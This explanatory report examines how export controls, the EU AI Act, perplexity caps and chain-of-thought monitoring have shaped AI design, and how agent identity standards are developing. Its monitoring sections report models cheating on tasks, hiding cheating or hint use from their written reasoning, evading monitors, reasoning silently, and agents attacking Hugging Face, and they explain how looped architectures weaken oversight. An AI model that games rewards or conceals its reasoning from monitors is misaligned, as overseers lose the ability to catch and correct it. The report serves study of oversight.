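The best evidence that a regulatory measure influenced AI design comes from export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered a chip only if it was very fast at arithmetic and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, so officials expected slow connections to hold back training.

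Nvidia responded by making chips with data rates under the limit. The A800 was a version of its A100 with the rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023 with the rate cut from 900 to 400. Both were as fast as the originals at the arithmetic that AI training mostly uses. In October 2023 officials replaced the data-rate limit with a limit on processing power that covered both chips, but by then Chinese companies had bought many of them.

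DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues explain how the hardware influenced their design. V3 is a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Its sparse layers each contain 256 specialised parts, called experts, and the model sends every token to eight of them. The engineers describe an arrangement of 64 chips in eight servers:

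1. Chips within a server can exchange about 160 gigabytes a second in practice, while each chip's link to other servers carries about 40.
2. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, its data would have to cross the slow links up to eight times.
3. The engineers therefore put the experts into eight groups of 32, with one group in each server, and let each token use experts in no more than four servers.
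4. The data crosses to each of those servers once and then travels to the right chips over the faster internal connections.

The four-server limit is part of the model because it affects which experts handle a token. The engineers also avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, a common technique that works poorly when connections inside a server are slow.

The rule clearly changed Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia made the A800 and H800 only to comply with it. It probably also changed how DeepSeek divided up the work of training, since Nvidia had slowed the connections inside each server. The evidence that it changed the model's architecture is weaker. The four-server limit reduces traffic between servers, and those links could have been just as slow in an unrestricted H100 cluster. Sparse models were also in use years before the export rule. Moonshot, another Chinese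 company, trained its Kimi K2 on H800s in 2025 with a similar sparse design but without grouping the experts, so the chips did not force every company to group them.

V3's compute comes to 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Nothing in DeepSeek's paper suggests the company was trying to stay below it, and there is no good public evidence that any developer has chosen a design for that reason.

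### A law about uses meets a general-purpose model

The EU originally planned to regulate AI systems by their use, not by training compute. The Commission's draft of April 2021 banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict requirements on high-risk ones, including hiring, credit scoring and some police work. It placed few or no requirements on most other systems.

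This works for software with a stated purpose, such as ranking job applicants. It works poorly for a general-purpose model, which can rank applicants, write computer viruses and help with homework, because the developer does not know in advance what customers will do with it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were still amending the draft. Both added provisions on general-purpose AI. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models. That December, negotiators settled on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stronger ones for the most capable, with the threshold set at 10²⁵ FLOP.

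The long negotiation gave the EU time to correct its first assumption before the law took effect. A law passed in 2021 would have needed amending almost immediately. But the EU based the correction on the models of 2023, whose abilities came mainly from pretraining.

### Deadlines before standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. A company must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. The Act leaves the technical details to European standards. Once the Commission has formally accepted a standard, a company that follows it can presume that its system complies. Without one, the company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and regulators may disagree.

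In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, which would have given companies over a year to prepare. The two bodies missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, but their target was the end of 2026, several months after companies would have had to comply.

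The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. It wanted the duties to begin once it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and the EU postponed the duties in 2026:

- For the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, they moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
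- For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, they moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

As of December 2026, the Act's main high-risk duties do not yet apply. Its original bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025.

The Help America Vote Act also set a deadline before its standards were ready, and American counties bought machines that they later had to replace. The EU moved its deadline instead, so fewer companies will have built their systems around requirements that might change. But the delay also means that someone turned down for a job by a poorly tested system in 2027 will not have the protection the AI Act was meant to provide.

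The Commission's first proposal might have avoided another mismatch, but it would have let slow committees delay the law, and companies that disliked the duties have people on those committees. Fixed dates prevent that, but like the original dates, they depend on a guess about how long the standards will take.

### OpenAI's proposal to cap perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure other than training compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported how well its models predict text after pretraining and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set safety standards.

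The measure is called perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as it would be between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the first three loss figures below, and Pachocki's essay gives the last.

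| Loss | Perplexity | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Models begin to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set further limits in the same way.

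Perplexity avoids one weakness of compute as a measure. If a company finds a way to train with less compute, its model still predicts text just as well, so it stays just as close to the limit. This matters because progress has accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous three years. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but takes about five months at the new rate of 0.156. However, OpenAI concedes that the test data is limited, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the change may be an artefact of measurement.

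### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the later o3 also has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and scores 149. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

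A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

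Kaplan's last objection was that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which he said "may be a more dangerous path." Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Like the inspection charge in the worked example based on Arthur's model, such a cap would favour the rival approach whether or not it is safer. Kaplan's argument is a prediction, because nobody has tried a perplexity cap, and laboratories already have strong commercial reasons to expand reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's data supports the premise that laboratories could make progress through reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the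 loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

The objection is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, because he also suggested "other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies disagree more about how much weight to give pretraining than about whether to use several measures. Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project think even a simple cap would help, because companies could add limits on later training once they had agreed to the first cap.

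They also warn that a cap would let companies keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the cap ended or somebody stole the methods, models could improve very quickly. They would prefer a cap that also limited this research.

### Comparing scores between companies

A limit on loss per token that applies to several companies needs a common scale, because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69, which is in the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

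Calculating the loss per character instead of per token would remove this distortion. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, since each now uses its own private code. Larsen and his colleagues think an outside body could easily assemble a common test. That body would have to keep the text secret, because a company could lower its model's loss by training on the text, or raise the loss by training the model to do badly on it.

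Someone must also check the results. The Rupture Brief reports that Pachocki's essay names no one to judge them, while Kaplan's reply includes independent evaluators working inside the laboratories.

### The four questions

EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold nine months after the release of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with more compute than that. The agreement still came before the spread of reasoning models, which made training compute a weaker proxy for capability before any company had to comply. The high-risk rules lag much further behind the systems they govern, since employers and banks were using automated scoring years before the Commission's first draft.

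The regulators who set the compute thresholds assumed that a model's abilities come mainly from training, and those who wrote the export rule assumed that slower connections would hold Chinese developers back. The Commission assumed in its first draft that an AI system has a definite purpose. A cap on perplexity alone would make sense only if a model became dangerous mainly by getting better at predicting text.

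Reasoning models and sparse designs would almost certainly have spread without these rules, because they gave developers better results for their money. American and European companies adopted both even though the export rule did not restrict their chips. But Nvidia would not have made the A800 and H800 without the export rule.

Officials took a year to change the export rule, and DeepSeek could keep using H800s even after the ban on their sale, so the old rule still affected its work. Moving a compute threshold costs little in itself because no one has to replace a model, though newly covered companies would have to pay for safety plans and reports. The EU's revision had worse effects. Companies that prepared for August 2026 paid for some work earlier than they needed to, and people subject to high-risk systems must wait 12 to 16 months longer for protection.

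## Reading a model's reasoning: a monitoring method and the design that weakens it

American officials wrote the chip export rule to slow Chinese AI development, not to make AI easier to oversee. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a more direct test of whether oversight tools influence AI design. By then, OpenAI monitored its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. It had reportedly built Astra with a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

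The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A second AI model often does the monitoring. It reads the first model's actions, its chain of thought or both, and flags anything suspicious for software to block or a person to review.

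### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model runs every token through the same number of layers, whether the problem is hard or easy. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, and the last layer's output determines the next token.

The model can carry a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it as a token and then reading it. Suppose a problem takes 250 steps, each depending on the one before, and each layer can do one step. A model with 100 layers must write down its result after step 100, and again after step 200, before it can finish. Real calculations don't divide so neatly, but the limit still applies. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the standard design, any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

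People can usually read a model's reasoning because models learn to write from human language. Developers have also mostly rewarded reasoning models for correct answers, without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself, so the models have had little pressure to make it look innocent. Some models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before cheating on a task.

A model needs to write out its reasoning to do a hard task, but on easier tasks it may do so only because of a tendency that further training can change. A monitor that reads this reasoning is therefore more dependable on hard tasks, and Korbak and colleagues thought that many of the most serious harms, such as a model sabotaging research or copying itself to another computer, would probably require difficult reasoning.

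OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026).

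### How recurrent depth works

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the formula for how many layers each token effectively passes through:

effective depth = layers run once + (looped layers × number of passes)

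A model that has 100 layers and runs 60 of them twice has an effective depth of 40 + (60 × 2) = 160. In the 250-step example, it would have to write down one intermediate result instead of two.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers looped | Passes | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Example above | 100 | 60 | 2 | 160 |
| Geiping and colleagues' research model | 8 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
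| ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 |

The idea goes back at least to a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer. Jonas Geiping and colleagues revived interest in it in February 2025 with *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, which described a 3.5-billion-parameter model whose scores on some reasoning tests rose with the number of passes. A Google paper from the same year found that a looped model can nearly match an ordinary model of the same effective depth on many reasoning tasks, according to 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026).

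Looping 60 of 100 layers takes about 60 per cent more arithmetic for each token but needs no extra memory for parameters. Counting arithmetic alone, the model becomes cheaper to run if it can solve a problem in fewer than about 63 tokens instead of 100. Part of the commercial benefit thus comes from the model writing less, which also worries the people who monitor it.

In theory, looping could remove much of the text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which a model works through several steps internally and writes only the last. At three steps per token, a 12-step calculation would leave four written results. The paper also notes that a model may struggle to learn many hidden steps, because ordinary training teaches it to predict the next written token and gives no direct feedback on the steps in between.

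### What researchers asked developers to do

Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025. The group included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They called monitorability "fragile" and listed several ways to lose it. Heavier reinforcement learning might lead models away from readable English. Developers might reward models for reasoning that looks good, which would teach the models to tidy it up. New architectures, such as Geiping's, might let models reason without writing their reasoning down.

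They asked developers to do three things:

- develop standard tests of monitorability;
- publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks;
- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

They suggested that a developer might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody could monitor, and explain the decision in the system card if it released the model. They did not propose a ban or a minimum score. They also warned that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning text in its current form could rule out better safety methods, such as training models to reason more safely.

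OpenAI then built some of the tests. In March 2026 it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which reported that leading models were poor at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. OpenAI began including a measure of this ability in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In April it released many of its monitorability tests for others to use. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described monitorability as an important part of the company's safety strategy.

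OpenAI also has a policy against grading models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. It has admitted accidentally breaking this policy with several models, though its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability as a result.

### Astra and the fear of a precedent

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source said the technique was recurrent depth.

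Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

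Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about its effect on other laboratories. They told Kahn that OpenAI's example would make the technique normal, and that competitors would take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Their concern resembles Arthur's model of adoption, in which the first few choices have the most influence. If engineers learn to train looped models well and write software for them, each later laboratory will find looping easier to adopt than the first one did.

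Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra's effective depth could be up to 200, which would include the 160-layer example. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and OpenAI said it had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* reports that Pachocki wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

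Astra's system card nevertheless reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack quotes the card as describing "a decrease in the extent to which Astra's chain of thought contains incriminating information". Astra's reasoning was shorter and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and the model more often wrote almost no reasoning. OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the decline.

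### What OpenAI found when it looked for causes

In November OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of where the decline might come from. It examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. The researchers used two proxies for monitorability. The first was how well a model can reason without writing anything, and the second was controllability, or how well it can follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning. A high score on either suggests that a monitor will learn less from the text.

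| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Better reasoning without text |
| Some changes to architecture | Better reasoning without text |
| More reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on model-generated text | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It called both proxies imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can follow instructions about its reasoning may never receive any.

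The finding about pretraining matters most, because every developer wants lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence of a strong link between a model's perplexity and what it can do without writing out its reasoning. A perplexity cap would therefore also slow this loss of monitorability, whatever its other faults.

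In September, OpenAI said that architecture did not cause the decline in Astra. In November, it reported that some architectural changes do improve silent reasoning, which is awkward for the company. The two statements are compatible if Astra's particular changes were small. But OpenAI chose the design and also did most of the research on whether it caused the decline.

### An outside test of looped models

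Wang and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, tested the effect of looping on models that anyone can download. They gave each model a question and a hint, then checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Their score allows for answers a model could have found without the hint.

Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of answers right without the hint and 80 per cent with it. At least half of its correct answers with the hint depend on it, so a good monitor should flag at least half of those answers. A monitor that flags only 30 per cent of them scores 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60 per cent, and one that flags half or more scores 100 per cent.

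The researchers then changed the number of passes in ByteDance's Ouro models, which normally make four. In the benchmark's stress tests, the smaller model became much harder to monitor on three of the eight tasks when it made eight passes:

| Task | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

The scores stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. The declines do not seem to result from the model doing worse at the tasks or writing less. The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor.

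These results make it unlikely that looping always destroys monitorability, but they show that it can seriously reduce it. They are weak evidence of how much looping affected Astra, because the Ouro models are far smaller, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and eight passes is twice their usual setting. The comparison with ordinary models is also noisy, because those models were trained on different data.

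### The AI Security Institute's warnings

AISI had predicted a decline before Astra appeared. For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. The report considered how AI might become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor judged oversight decent at the time, since people could usually catch models that deliberately misbehaved, but thought researchers might be "playing on easy-mode".

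By December the institute had test results. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. They also found that recent models were better at avoiding monitors than earlier ones.

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model AISI had previously tested solved problems that would take the same student about six minutes.

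If Pachocki's figure is right, the gap is hard to explain by depth alone. A model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can do at most twice as many steps in a row before it has to write something, yet the student time rose almost sevenfold from one generation of models to the next. A better model can also do more with each layer, for instance by recognising a shortcut that a weaker one would miss. But student time is a rough measure of difficulty, and nobody knows how it relates to layers, so a modest increase in depth might be enough to let a model solve a whole new class of problems.

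### Did the monitoring method restrain the design?

OpenAI says it held back on looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning, and Pachocki had put his name to the request that developers weigh this. The best evidence for the company's claim would be a record that it had tried a deeper model, found it performed better and rejected it because its reasoning was harder to read. Pachocki's reply in September offered only one number and a statement of intent.

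Restraint may have other causes. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, point out that leading models have stayed at around 100 layers for six years, most of which passed before anyone worried about preserving reasoning text. Laboratories may also have avoided looping because it is hard to teach a model hidden steps. But Vegesna and Dahal found that greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient in their small experiments, and they project a factor of 3.1 for very large models. If that is right, laboratories will face growing pressure to go deeper, and OpenAI's restraint will become easier to test.

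The critics think the method failed to restrain OpenAI, because the company adopted recurrence and released a model it knew was harder to monitor. They describe the outcome fairly, but "redline" overstates what developers had agreed to. The 2025 paper asked them to weigh monitorability and report it, which a developer could do and still choose a less monitorable design. OpenAI did report the decline. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observed that nobody seemed to be in charge of the trade-off between better models and models that people can monitor.

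Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, attributes shorter reasoning mostly to greater ability rather than to architecture, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes that it has to go back and correct. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable.

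According to Astra's system card, the text often lacked the evidence monitors needed, so its length is not quite the issue. But OpenAI's November study and the comparison between looped and ordinary models both support the broader claim that scale matters. Ability is probably the largest cause of Astra's decline, and architecture contributed an unknown amount.

This explanation is compatible with either view of OpenAI's decision. The company may really have limited looping to keep the model easy to monitor, and the model became harder to monitor anyway. In that case, the tool influenced the architecture but did not preserve what it was meant to protect. A rule against recurrent depth would probably have slowed the decline, but a laboratory could follow it and still lose most of its ability to read a model's reasoning by training a better model with an ordinary architecture.

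The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that largely restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. The method also improved undegraded models on three safety benchmarks. Korbak and colleagues warned that training the reasoning text directly could teach a model to write what looks good to monitors. The paper tries to avoid this, but only tests on much larger models will show whether the method works on the systems that matter most.

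### Was reasoning text ever good evidence?

Some researchers doubted the method long before Astra. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University argue that people mistake a model's reasoning text for a record of thought because it looks like one. In a 2025 experiment, they trained small models to find paths through mazes using worked solutions from different mazes. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct solutions, and sometimes better. The text evidently helped the models reach an answer without explaining how they reached it.

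Anthropic's researchers found a related problem in ordinary models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they slipped hints into questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports later research showing that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

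Defenders can answer that a model does not need to write out its reasoning to copy a hint, so these tests cover the cases where the method was always weakest. They can add that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read the reasoning. The method is therefore still worth having, provided nobody treats reasoning that shows no misbehaviour as proof that the model is safe. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, takes roughly this position in *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026), where he accepts that the method is imperfect but objects to making it worse.

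The AISI results weaken this defence, which depends on dangerous plans being too hard to carry out without written reasoning. As models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, fewer dangerous tasks will require it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff add in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that models which reason at length without text may also drift further from human ways of thinking, because human language no longer constrains them. The sceptics were probably wrong to dismiss the method in 2025, when models still needed written reasoning for most difficult work, but their objections apply more strongly to each new generation of models.

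### Reporting a decline, and answering for it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared within a week of the 2025 paper. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code turns the researchers' request to report monitorability into a formal report to a specific office. The code's examples of what to report include new architectures and reasoning that has become harder for people to read.

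OpenAI signed the code in 2025, so the duty covers Astra. The duty does not require a model to be monitorable, and the public does not automatically see the full report. The report's value depends on how officials use it. They could compare filings from several companies and notice a general decline in monitorability that no single company had reason to announce. Unlike outsiders, they could also demand the evidence behind a claim such as "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

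Readable reasoning also matters for legal accountability. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, with two colleagues, argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. A human official may refuse such an order out of conscience or fear of punishment, and replacing that official with an obedient AI agent would remove this check. If governments adopted such a requirement, investigators would need to know whether an agent had broken the law deliberately, by mistake or because someone told it to, and its actions alone might not show which. Its written reasoning can help, as written reasoning did after the Hugging Face attack, but a court would have to remember how often models leave things out of it.

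At least one other laboratory, Google, has disclosed relevant evidence since 2025. Its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning text. Over the run, the share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention its cheating rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same.

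Such disclosures are useful, but they do not commit a laboratory to rejecting a better model because it is harder to monitor. A laboratory that made this commitment alone could lose customers to one that did not. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, which would reduce that risk.

### The four questions

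Monitoring came before the design that weakens it. Developers were reading chains of thought by 2025, and OpenAI released its tests more than four months before Astra. Geiping's research model was already public when Korbak and colleagues wrote their warning, but no leading laboratory was known to have used that design in a product. Oversight came early compared with the other cases, but it consisted of tests and a voluntary request, and models did not have to reach a set score.

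The monitors' developers assumed that a model would need to write down any long calculation, and that it would do so in language a person could follow. Both assumptions depended on the limits of models at the time. The IAEA tracks materials that every nuclear bomb needs, whereas these monitors read written reasoning, which a better model may not need.

It is too early to say which architecture will win. Written reasoning spread because it made models more capable, and being able to monitor it was a fortunate by-product. Models that need less written reasoning would almost certainly have appeared without recurrent depth, because ordinary improvements in pretraining also reduce the need for it. The evidence that concern about monitoring kept Astra shallower than it would otherwise have been is mainly OpenAI's word.

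Undoing the design would be expensive because a laboratory would have to retrain a finished model, at least partly, to remove its loops. Replacing the monitors would cost less but be harder to do. Developers can watch a model's actions more closely or read its internal signals, but neither method yet shows what the model intends as plainly as written reasoning does. The laboratories would pay for new tools, but until those tools worked, much of the risk would fall on the customers and outsiders whose systems an agent can reach.

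## Identity and registration for AI agents: a case still being decided

An AI agent is a system that acts on its own over many steps, for instance by comparing suppliers, filling in a form and paying. Usually only a developer can read its chain of thought. The organizations it contacts, such as banks, websites or public offices, often cannot tell who sent it, what it is allowed to do or who is responsible for its mistakes. If its user has given it a password, these organizations may not even know that they are dealing with an agent.

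Engineers and lawyers are working on identity and registration for AI agents while the agents spread. The protocols that connect agents to other software are in wide use, but most of the systems that would identify an agent to a stranger are still drafts or proposals.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Maya asks an agent to buy a printer for at most £200 by Friday, and the agent starts a second agent to compare prices. With a complete identity system, the purchase would involve four kinds of check:

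1. **Identity.** Maya's agent signs its request to the shop with a secret key. An identity provider has already vouched that the key belongs to an agent run by a particular company.
2. **Delegated permission.** Maya's bank issues a digital token that allows one payment of up to £200 before Friday. The agent gives its helper a narrower permission, to read prices but not to pay.
3. **Logging.** The shop, the bank and the company that runs the agent each record which agent acted, when, and under whose permission. If the wrong printer arrives, they can work out whether Maya, the agent or the shop made the mistake.
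4. **Revocation.** If Maya changes her mind, her bank cancels the token and the payment fails. If the agent is misbehaving for many customers, the identity provider can cancel its key.

Identity and permission are separate matters. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that you can know which software is making a request and still know little about whether to allow it. The shop can also confirm that the agent may spend £200 without learning Maya's name.

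Today Maya is more likely to give the agent her own password. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this as a common pattern. The shop's records then show that Maya bought the printer, whatever the agent did. Developers often give agents long-lived keys instead, and these work for anyone who steals them. Asking Maya to approve every step is not a good substitute, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

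### What exists so far

| Job | Published standards | In use | Draft or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | SPIFFE, for software inside organisations | Companies' own lists of agents; signed web requests from some hosted agents | A public register of agents |
| Permission | OAuth 2.0, with additions for narrow permissions | OAuth tokens, but also shared passwords and long-lived keys | Permissions that narrow each time one agent delegates to another |
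| Logging | Little that is specific to agents | Separate logs at each company | A record that follows a task from agent to agent |
| Revocation | Cancelling an OAuth token | Cancelling keys and tokens one service at a time | Suspending an agent everywhere at once |

OAuth is the system behind the screen where you allow one app to use your account on another. SPIFFE gives each program in a company's network its own identity. Together they can handle many agents that work inside a single organisation, and firms already sell products for this. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* listed 16 such products in November 2026, two of them with open-source versions.

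Maya's purchase is harder because the shop has no control over her agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, is looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. Google published a payments protocol in September 2025 in which the user signs a statement of what the agent may buy. Work on tracing a task through several agents is less advanced. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) discussed it in November 2026 at an exploratory session, which it holds before deciding whether to start formal work.

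NIST began its own project in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Its questions included whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains, so it leaves out much of the shop's problem.

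In its August post, NIST said that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and that its permissions should be narrow and short-lived. On 27 October it followed this with non-binding advice for designers, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In August Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said that federal agencies themselves had no unified system for identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

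### The connection protocols that spread first

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to use outside tools, such as a calendar or a company database. Anthropic released it in November 2024 without rules for authorisation, which means checking what a connecting program may do. The second version added them in March 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, and the fifth tightened them in July 2026.

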